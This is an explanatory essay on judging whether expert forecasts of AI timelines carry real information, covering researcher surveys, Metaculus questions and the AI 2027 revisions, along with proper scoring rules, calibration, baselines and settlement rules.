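# How to tell whether expert forecasts of AI timelines carry real information

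## What would it mean for AI timeline forecasts to carry information?

An AI timeline forecast gives a date, or a set of probabilities over dates, for when AI will reach a defined capability. Most public debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, though the exact definition varies by source. Forecasts of AGI come from surveys of thousands of AI researchers, forecasting sites that continually update their estimates, models built by research groups, and interviews with the heads of AI companies.

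By most accounts AGI does not exist yet, so nobody can mark the main prediction right or wrong. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That was a small online poll, and it mainly shows that a date means little without a definition. Meanwhile, the forecast dates keep moving. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016, asking when machines will outdo people at every task. The year by which the typical respondent gave this even odds moved from 2061 in the first round to 2042 in the December 2024 round, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the central date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues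 (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

Nobody can tell from the dates alone whether forecasters saw something coming or adjusted after reading the same headlines as everyone else.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is a useful example. In early 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems plausibly overtake people across a wide range of tasks by 2027. In February 2026 its members judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and they moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In August the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had moved only slightly earlier. Then on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought a "Superhuman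 AI Researcher" was likely to arrive in 2027. That milestone, which is narrower than AGI, is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

A report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, changed their minds more than anything else. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The group inferred from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the group's own model.

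People should change their forecasts when evidence comes in, and Lifland and colleagues go on to ask in print why their model was wrong. But if 2027 turns out to be right, much of the credit would belong to METR, whose estimate anyone could read. A group that always shifts its date toward the latest news will always look well informed, but its readers may learn nothing from it that they could not have learned from the news. Decades ago, weather forecasters worked out most of the methods needed to distinguish such a group from one with real foresight.

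### Who makes the forecasts

The largest samples come from the AI Impacts surveys. For the December 2024 round, which came out only in September 2026, the survey team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the team says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at these venues. The surveys focus on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

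Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's three points and combine the distributions into one (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The year in which the resulting curve crosses 50% is the median arrival date, the figure used in headlines. The same curve also gives the probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as the chance of HLMI by the end of 2030. Both the fitting and the combining require judgement, so a published median depends partly on the analyst's choices.

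The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs smaller, hand-picked panels. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and asks new questions every month. FRI described the early panel as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. In 2022, FRI also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 superforecasters and domain experts.

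The median dates from LEAP's AGI question depend on a definition and a condition that are easy to leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Experts put the 75% point of this conditional distribution at 2065. If one treats these medians as a single person's beliefs, the unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which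 by linear interpolation is about 2057. A journalist who reports 2050 without the condition therefore gives a date about seven years too early.

Anyone can post probabilities on Metaculus's public questions, and the site pools them into a community prediction. For moderators to decide a question about AGI, the site needs a settlement rule, a test fixed in advance that determines the answer. Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus's rules for AGI set a lower bar than many common definitions. Part of the 17-year gap between a Metaculus date of 2033 and a LEAP date of 2050 therefore reflects the difference in definitions. At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project is a handful of named people who publish their model, their personal dates and their reasons for changing them.

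### Two ways to score a probability

Scoring needs settled questions, which are forecasting questions whose answers people can now look up. (Forecasting sites say "resolved".) Let $r$ be the probability a forecaster reported, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

$$\text{Brier} = (r - y)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who reports 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25 either way. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the measure in 1950 for weather forecasts. His original version added up the error on both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large. Some publications still use that version, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same one.

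The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log} = \begin{cases} \ln r & \text{if the event happened} \\ \ln(1-r) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

On the log score, higher is better and zero is perfect. A forecast of 50% scores −0.69 whether or not the event happens. The log and Brier scores differ mostly in how heavily they penalize extreme confidence. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 99% scores worse than one of 95% by 0.08 on the Brier score, which can never exceed 1, and by 1.6 on the log score. A forecast of 100% gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

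Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. This is easy to check for the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but reports $r$. With probability $p$ the event happens and costs $(1-r)^2$; otherwise it costs $r^2$. The expected score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero at $r = p$. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. The expected log score, $p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r)$, is also best at $r = p$, the only point where its derivative is zero.

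A scoring rule that isn't proper can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a contest penalizes forecasters by the distance between report and outcome, $|r - y|$. A forecaster who believes the event has probability $p$ expects a penalty of $p + r(1-2p)$. This is a straight line in $r$, so anyone who believes the event is more likely than not does best by reporting 100%, even if they believe the probability is only 70%.

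Unfortunately the incentive works only where somebody eventually collects the score. On the date of AGI nobody has collected anything yet, and a forecaster's rewards in the meantime are attention and reputation, which follow no proper rule. (There is also the awkwardness that timeline forecasts change from month to month and that their event is still open, and both call for extra rules on top of these two.)

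### Calibration is the easy part

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a much weaker sign of a good forecaster than people often assume, as a toy example shows.

Suppose two forecasters predict ten events, five of which happen. The first says 50% every time and has an average squared error of 0.25. The second says 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens. The second forecaster's squared error is 0.04 on eight events and 0.64 on the other two, for an average of 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first could have made the same forecasts knowing only the 50% base rate.

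An exact identity sits behind this. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability $r_k$, with $n_k$ forecasts in group $k$ out of $N$ in all. Write $o_k$ for the share of events in that group that happened and $\bar{o}$ for the share that happened overall. Then

$$\text{mean Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(r_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

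Base uncertainty belongs to the questions and is the same for everyone who answers them; with five events out of ten it is 0.25. Discrimination is how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. For the second forecaster it is $(0.8-0.5)^2 = 0.09$ in one group and $(0.2-0.5)^2 = 0.09$ in the other, and 0.25 minus 0.09 gives the 0.16. (The technical literature calls this term "resolution", an unlucky word in a field where questions also "resolve".)

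It helps to add two overconfident forecasters who sort the ten events into the same two groups but state more extreme numbers.

| Probabilities given to the two groups | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.183 | −0.64 |
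| 99% and 1% | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

The forecaster in the third row is badly calibrated but still more useful than the one in the first, because a reader who knew about the overconfidence could make the probabilities less extreme and recover the 0.16. The first row has no information to recover. The forecaster in the fourth row comfortably beats the fence-sitter on the Brier score but loses on the log score. Both results are legitimate, because the two scores differ in how heavily they penalize giving 1% to something that then happens. There is a good case for the log score's heavier penalty on questions where a forecaster's near-certainty might stop anyone from preparing.

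So a forecasting platform's advertised calibration is encouraging only to a limited degree. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about one million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, with systematic bias in some highly important areas. That result rules out gross error in most domains, but it doesn't show how well the forecasts distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

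The best-known result on discrimination concerns lead time, the time between a forecast and the event or deadline. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts. That is a large advantage, but it was measured at 300 days, and the AGI dates that most people quote are years or decades away.

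Calibration also has an unavoidable problem here, because it is a property of many forecasts and the arrival of AGI is one event. If someone says "50% by 2040", that forecast alone cannot make them calibrated or uncalibrated, whether or not AGI arrives by then.

### Compared with what?

The forecaster with 0.16 beat a coin. That is a low standard, and whether it means anything depends on what else a reader could have done. A baseline is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "continue the trend", that a forecaster must beat to show skill. The usual measure of skill is the proportional improvement over it:

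$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's mean Brier}}{\text{baseline's mean Brier}}$$

A score of 0.16 is a skill of 36% relative to the coin. But suppose anyone could have used a rule of thumb to sort the ten events into the same two groups, with the same 80% and 20%. The forecaster would be as calibrated and discriminating as before, but would have zero skill relative to that rule because the forecasts add nothing to it.

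How large an improvement looks depends heavily on the rule chosen for comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports games and 6% on film revenues. The sports gain is small because the outcome of a match is mostly luck, which leaves little room to improve. The simple sports model, which used home advantage and the teams' win-loss records, had beaten a model with home advantage alone by just 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4. The market's edge was therefore half as big as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

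For AI, the natural baseline is to continue a trend, and the trends mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. People debating timelines often cite METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human effort, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute told its panel that the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours and asked what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

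One way to judge these forecasts is to compare them with a simple rule that extends a past trend. Someone who assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months would have predicted growth from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 hours in December, which matches the experts' forecast. Someone who assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted about 6.4 hours. The quality of the forecast therefore depends on which trend the forecaster assumed, and which one was right was still an open question at the time. The writer Benjamin Todd, a panel member who predicted 6 hours, explains his own earlier errors this way in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The rule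 used for comparison has to be one that a reader could have picked on the day of the forecast, so it would be unfair to mark Todd or anyone else against the fast trend just because it turned out to be right.

Forecasts are easier to evaluate when they openly depart from the trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while extrapolating the existing trend gave 6.8%. The difference is what the experts' judgment added to the trend. If growth comes in below 4.4%, the midpoint, the experts will have been closer than the extrapolation.

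As a working definition, a forecast carries real information to the extent that it scores better than what a reader could have produced on the same date from public data and a simple rule. The improvement can come from any source, including private knowledge (20 of the 76 industry members of LEAP's early panel worked at one of five leading AI companies) or better judgement about facts that everybody has.

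*Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) puts this in terms of money, with a test in which a Sceptic bets against a Forecaster at the Forecaster's own odds. The Sceptic starts with a capital of 1. Before each outcome, the Forecaster announces probabilities, and the Sceptic chooses a non-negative payoff for each possible outcome so that the expected payoff under those probabilities is exactly 1. The Sceptic's capital is then multiplied by the payoff for the outcome that occurs. If the Forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that the Sceptic's capital *ever* reaches some level $c$ is at most $1/c$. The larger the Sceptic's capital grows, therefore, the more it discredits the Forecaster.

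In this version of the game, the baseline supplies the Forecaster's probabilities and the expert plays the Sceptic. If the baseline gives an outcome probability $b$ and the expert gives it $q$, the rules allow a bet that multiplies the expert's capital by $q/b$ if that outcome occurs. Against a baseline of 50%, an expert who says 80% multiplies their capital by 1.6 if the event happens and by 0.4 if it does not. The logarithm of the expert's final capital equals the expert's total log score minus the baseline's. In this sense, an expert's forecasts carry information beyond the baseline if the expert can use them to make money by betting against someone who offers the baseline's odds.

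In the example with ten events, the expert wins eight bets and loses two, ending with $1.6^8 \times 0.4^2 \approx 6.9$. On the scale that Vovk borrows from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a final capital between about 3.2 and 10 is "substantial" evidence against the baseline, 10 to 32 is strong, and only above 100 is it decisive. Ten more questions with the same pattern would bring the capital to 47. So even a forecaster with a large edge needs a couple of dozen settled questions before an outsider should be much impressed, and one with a small edge needs far more.

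For example, in the summer of 2026 ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a head-to-head scale where zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that wide about 93% of the time. Vovk's test also requires someone to fix the protocol beforehand and record every outcome under it, which rarely happens with AI punditry. Without that requirement, anyone could show a large profit on paper by going back through old interviews and counting only the correct predictions.

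### Where evidence can come from

The most direct evidence comes from forecasts on questions that have since been settled, and there are now more of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. LEAP's short-range questions have begun to settle too. However, all these questions concern nearer and narrower developments than AGI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts to calibrate against among the field's main weaknesses. Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks is evidence about a forecast for the 2040s only if there is an argument that both depend on the same skill.

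One can study a forecaster's revisions while the main question is still open. Rational forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will move next (the martingale property), so a long drift in one direction needs explaining. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks named individuals and finds that in 2025 only one of them, Todd, moved his date earlier, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. Tracking individuals matters because a group's median can shift just from a change in who answers. A revision made before the public evidence appears is also much more informative than one made the week after, and the AI Futures Project made its November 2026 revision after the evidence was public.

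Readers can also check whether forecasts contradict one another without waiting to see which come true. In the December 2024 survey, respondents' median date for HLMI was 2042. The median date for all occupations becoming automatable was 2098, 56 years later. Yet machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would seem to make all, or nearly all, occupations automatable. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so wide, but thinks definitions and wording probably account for part of it. A reader who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers has picked one of two answers that researchers gave to nearly the same question.

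Agreement among forecasts is stronger evidence when the forecasts are independent. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power strengthens the signal because these methods are independent, but there are reasons to doubt that they are. The AI Futures Project moved its dates in November mainly because of one METR report, and LEAP's panelists answer questions directly about METR's benchmark. Within LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, where chance alone would give about 5%. The four groups may have reached similar views separately, or they may have read the same few sources, in which case a median over several hundred panelists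 rests on much less evidence than its sample size suggests.

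## Which AI predictions can be shown wrong?

A forecast can be scored only if some possible future would contradict it. Many public predictions about AI fail this test. People usually blame hedging, a word that covers three different habits, only two of which are harmful.

"AGI could come soon" is hard to show wrong because the wording is vague. "Human-level AI by 2030" has a firm date but doesn't define the event, so two people could look at the same machine in 2030 and disagree about whether it counts. Forecasters also hedge by spreading probabilities over a wide range of dates. Anyone can score such a forecast, even though it can sound like the most evasive of the three.

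By July 2025, 1,663 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Collectively, they gave this milestone, which falls well short of most definitions of AGI, a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. The middle half of their distribution covers more than four years, but each probability has its own deadline and can be scored separately. The 25% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06 if no such system existed by 28 December 2025, and 0.56 if one did.

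A forecaster who spreads probability over many years gets a worse score than one who put more of it on the right year. Someone who gives 1% to each of the next hundred years gets a log score of −4.6, whichever of those years AI arrives in. Someone who gave the right year 20% gets −1.6. Saying only that AI "could" arrive by some year carries no such penalty, because it gives no probability to score.

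### The trouble with "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies circulated an estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he replied that his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

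No invasion came, so the Brier score would have been 0.04 for the board member at 20%, 0.42 for Kent and 0.64 for the member at 80%. The published sentence was therefore either an excellent forecast or a bad one, depending on whose probability is used.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, and "probably not" about 30%, each with a stated margin. He wanted to keep "possible" for cases where analysts could give no odds, and to forbid phrases such as "serious possibility". He called the colleagues who resisted him the poets, but admitted they had one strong argument: many readers are poets too, and will miss the precision however carefully the writer puts it in. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by his colleague David Wark, gave them some support. It found general agreement on "probable"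 and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other phrases. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a much later survey of 1,700 people in which "real possibility" covered about 20% to 80%, the same range as on Kent's board.

Vague words cause misunderstanding, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters, argues that they also protect the people who use them. In *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (2015), he complains that such forecasts "can later be spun as correct no matter what happens". In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe how forecasters defend failed predictions by saying that the predicted event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. The second defence is especially convenient for AI forecasts, because someone who said in 2025 that AGI was "coming soon"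 can say the same in 2035 without admitting a mistake.

Translating a vague forecast into a probability can sometimes make it testable. Tetlock proposed that politically balanced panels of readers put numbers on pundits' words and let the pundits correct those numbers. When the economist Larry Summers wrote that the risks tilted "heavily" toward inflation below official targets, the panel read this as somewhere between 70% and 99% and settled on 85%. Superforecasters gave 72% on the same question. But if inflation had not stayed below target, Summers's Brier score would have been anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98, depending on which probability in the panel's range he meant. The method would be useful for AI executives' statements, though their scores would be uncertain for the same reason. It also cannot help much with an undefined event. A panel can guess how confident a speaker was, but it cannot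 work out what the speaker meant by "human-level AI" if the speaker never had a definite idea of it.

### Making a claim checkable

A checkable prediction names an event, a deadline and a probability. It also needs a rule for judging whether the event happened, and a dated record that the forecaster cannot edit later. Forecasts on many subjects can meet these requirements. The US intelligence community's tournament of 2011 to 2013 scored forecasts on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to naval clashes in the East China Sea.

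Suppose somebody says: "Human-level AI could be here soon." The repairs go roughly as follows.

1. **A probability.** "There is a 60% chance that human-level AI will be here soon." Readers now know how confident the speaker is, though not about what.
2. **A deadline.** "There is a 60% chance of human-level AI by 31 December 2030." The speaker can no longer plead that it is merely late.
3. **An event.** "There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2030 a commercially available AI system will do week-long remote projects as well as experienced professionals." This is narrower than "human-level AI", and the speaker may well object that it leaves out something important. That objection is worth having now and not in 2031.
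4. **A settlement rule.** An independent body draws 200 finished projects at random from ten named occupations. The answer is yes if a single system, working from the original briefs alone, produces work that blind reviewers rate at least as highly as the professional's on 150 of them. If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the question is void.
5. **A record.** The speaker posts the full text on a site that stamps the date and keeps earlier versions.

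The number 150 is arbitrary, and the clause that voids the question is risky because people may be more willing to pay for the test when they expect AI to pass it. A rule writer can't avoid every such choice, but can make them before the answer is known. Conditions should also be spelled out in advance. Forecasters often add "all else being equal", but Tetlock and colleagues point out that this never holds outside a laboratory. If the prediction assumes no war over Taiwan, the rule should specify what counts as a war and what happens to the question if one starts.

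Recording a forecast when it is made matters because even professionals can forget their past views. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, tries to reconstruct his. He can report that in 2020 his median forecast for weakly general AI was 2041, because he had entered it on Metaculus, but he doesn't know what he thought about AGI itself that year.

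### Settlement rules in practice

The Metaculus question on weakly general AI has one of the most detailed rules in use. A single system must do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a chatbot from a person by conversing with both;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret;
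- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified. For example, it should be able to explain its exam answers or report on its progress in the game. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on it.

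In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed that only the Atari game was left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. His list summarizes progress well, but it names three models, and the rule requires a single one. It also shows how hard it is to predict which part of a rule will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because only it pits the system against an opponent.

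A system could meet this rule without having the capability that most people mean by AGI. The tasks are all short, and a company could train one model on exactly these four, so the model might pass and still be unable to carry out a week of ordinary office work. A very capable system could also fail. Commercial chatbots refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, so an informed judge can identify one as a machine with a single question. AI companies seldom publish what is in their training data, so outsiders cannot check the clause about SAT exams. The rule also dates the event to the day someone first publicly described the successful system, so a ruling made in 2028 could place the event in 2025 and reverse the scores of everyone who had bet on that deadline.

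Metaculus also has a stricter question about the "first general AI system", with a longer Turing test. According to the copy of the rule on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, a full demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers, or a three-person committee vote can settle the question. Companies have commercial reasons to make confident statements, so the result could depend heavily on how "credible" is interpreted. In a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the odds were 76% that the system that settles the question would be one the market's creator would not call AGI. That market has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the creator's own feelings rather than on set criteria.

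The purest case of settlement by opinion comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the answers as 1% from superforecasters and 9% from domain experts. Using a thoughtful judge has a real advantage over a list of tests, because a person can notice that a system passed by a trick. But a forecast on this question is partly a forecast about Bostrom:

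$$P(\text{affirms}) = P(\text{AGI})\,P(\text{affirms} \mid \text{AGI}) + P(\text{no AGI})\,P(\text{affirms} \mid \text{no AGI})$$

Here "AGI" stands for whatever the forecaster means by it. Suppose she gives that a 5% chance by 2030. She thinks Bostrom would say so with 80% probability if it came, and sees a 4% chance that he would apply the word to something she considers less than AGI. Her answer should be 4% plus 3.8%, or 7.8%, and nearly half of it has nothing to do with AGI as she understands it. Bostrom may also change his standard as systems improve, raising it because each advance soon looks ordinary or lowering it because everybody around him has begun to use the term loosely. (For long-range versions of the question there is a simpler difficulty. Bostrom was born in 1973, and superforecasters also forecast whether he would affirm AGI by 2100.)

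The question of whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists can at least be scored, though a yes would be far more informative than a no. If he does, the superforecasters' 1% gets a log score of −4.6 and the experts' 9% gets −2.4. If he doesn't, the scores are −0.01 and −0.09, which are too close to show much about which group understood AI better.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects forecasts on these questions from 31 October 2022, when the predicted dates were decades apart.

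| Question | What settles it | Date of even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | The four tests, with a vote if people dispute the result | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Stricter tests, a developer's credible statement or a committee vote | 2040 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 2077 |

The last date is a linear interpolation between the superforecasters' 21% for 2050 and their 75% for 2100. The forecasters differed as well as the definitions, so we can't attribute the whole gap of about half a century to the definitions.

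### What happened to the dates in *AI 2027*

Readers can misinterpret even a well-specified forecast if they compare the wrong numbers from it. In a forecast that spreads probability over many years, the median for AI arrival is usually later than the mode, the single most likely year, because forecasters leave substantial probability for arrival decades from now.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her cumulative probability reaches 50% in the middle of 2029. A journalist who wrote down 2027 at the first interview and 2029 at the second would report a two-year delay, although the forecaster's probabilities had not changed.

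In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explains that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing *AI 2027*. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, while 2027 remained at or near the team's most likely year. The group later released a new model, and *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* reported on the change in its dates.

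According to the AI Futures Project, all four articles compared the old most likely year with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. These are different statistics, and the second can differ noticeably from the median of the model's full range of results. The articles also presented the new date as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from the website's default settings, which were Lifland's. This made the change look larger because Lifland expects AGI later. In January 2026, his median was the start of 2035, and Kokotajlo's was December 2030.

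On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of two to three years. The most likely year had moved less, to around 2028 or 2029. The group did push its forecasts later, as the newspapers reported, but by less than the newspapers' comparison implied.

The journalists can reasonably reply that a group putting a year in its title can expect people to treat that year as its forecast, and that the medians were much harder to find. The group partly concedes this. It calls the comparison wrong but "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year "very prominently", and Lifland accepts that the title helped focus attention on the exact year. The group has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, and the website now shows Kokotajlo's settings by default.

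The title is of little use for scoring because it gives no probability. In the interview, Lifland says Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%, as of the group's last full update. If AGI arrives by then, that forecast will get a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though the title will look prophetic.

Subtracting one median from another is also a misleading way to estimate the time between two events. Lifland's medians for an automated coder and for AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Both dates have long tails, and the median time between two events generally doesn't equal the gap between their median dates.

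### When the definition changes

Definitions have to change sometimes, because rule writers learn what their rules missed. Metaculus supplies a fairly clean example. In its original form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* used the name AGI for the four tests, while admitting that they set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on the site. The later version, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, has the more modest name and the same four tests. Anyone who forecast under the old title can still collect a score under the rule they originally read. (Some of them may have answered the title without reading the rule, which no later edit can repair.)

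In October 2025, the Metaculus community's estimate for AGI was 17 October 2027 on the question Anthony (2020) opened and June 2033 on a separate question with stricter tests. If Metaculus had instead added the stricter tests to the original question, the forecast date on its chart would have jumped nearly six years later overnight, even though no forecaster had changed their mind about AI.

A forecaster can change a question without moving the goalposts by leaving the old question as it was, accepting its score under the old rule, and opening a new question under a new name. Ideally they also publish a probability for both on the day of the switch, so that readers can see how much the new wording changes the forecast. If a sceptic gives weakly general AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a system then passes all four tests in time, the forecast scores 0.81. The sceptic may say, perhaps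 rightly, that the tests were poor and the system isn't intelligent in any interesting sense. That is a good reason to write a better test, but it doesn't change the old forecast's score.

When a forecaster's date slips, the size of the slip is hard to measure if the milestone has changed too. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. With the new model he switched to an "automated coder", which he describes as a lower milestone, and gave a median of 2032. Since a lower milestone should arrive sooner, his expectations had slipped by more than the two years between those dates. Calculating the full slip would require a 2025 forecast for the automated coder or a later one for the superhuman coder.

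## How should a forecast be scored when it changes or its event has not happened?

Suppose a forecasting site posts a question in January on whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of the year, and a system passes at the end of October. Anna says 60% throughout. Ben says 20% for the first five months, then reads that a system has nearly passed and says 95% for the next five.

If the site scores only the forecasts in place when the question closes, Ben wins easily, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against Anna's 0.16. If it averages scores over the ten months, Anna still gets 0.16, but Ben gets about 0.32, because his five months at 0.64 count as much as his five months at 0.0025. That is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% throughout.

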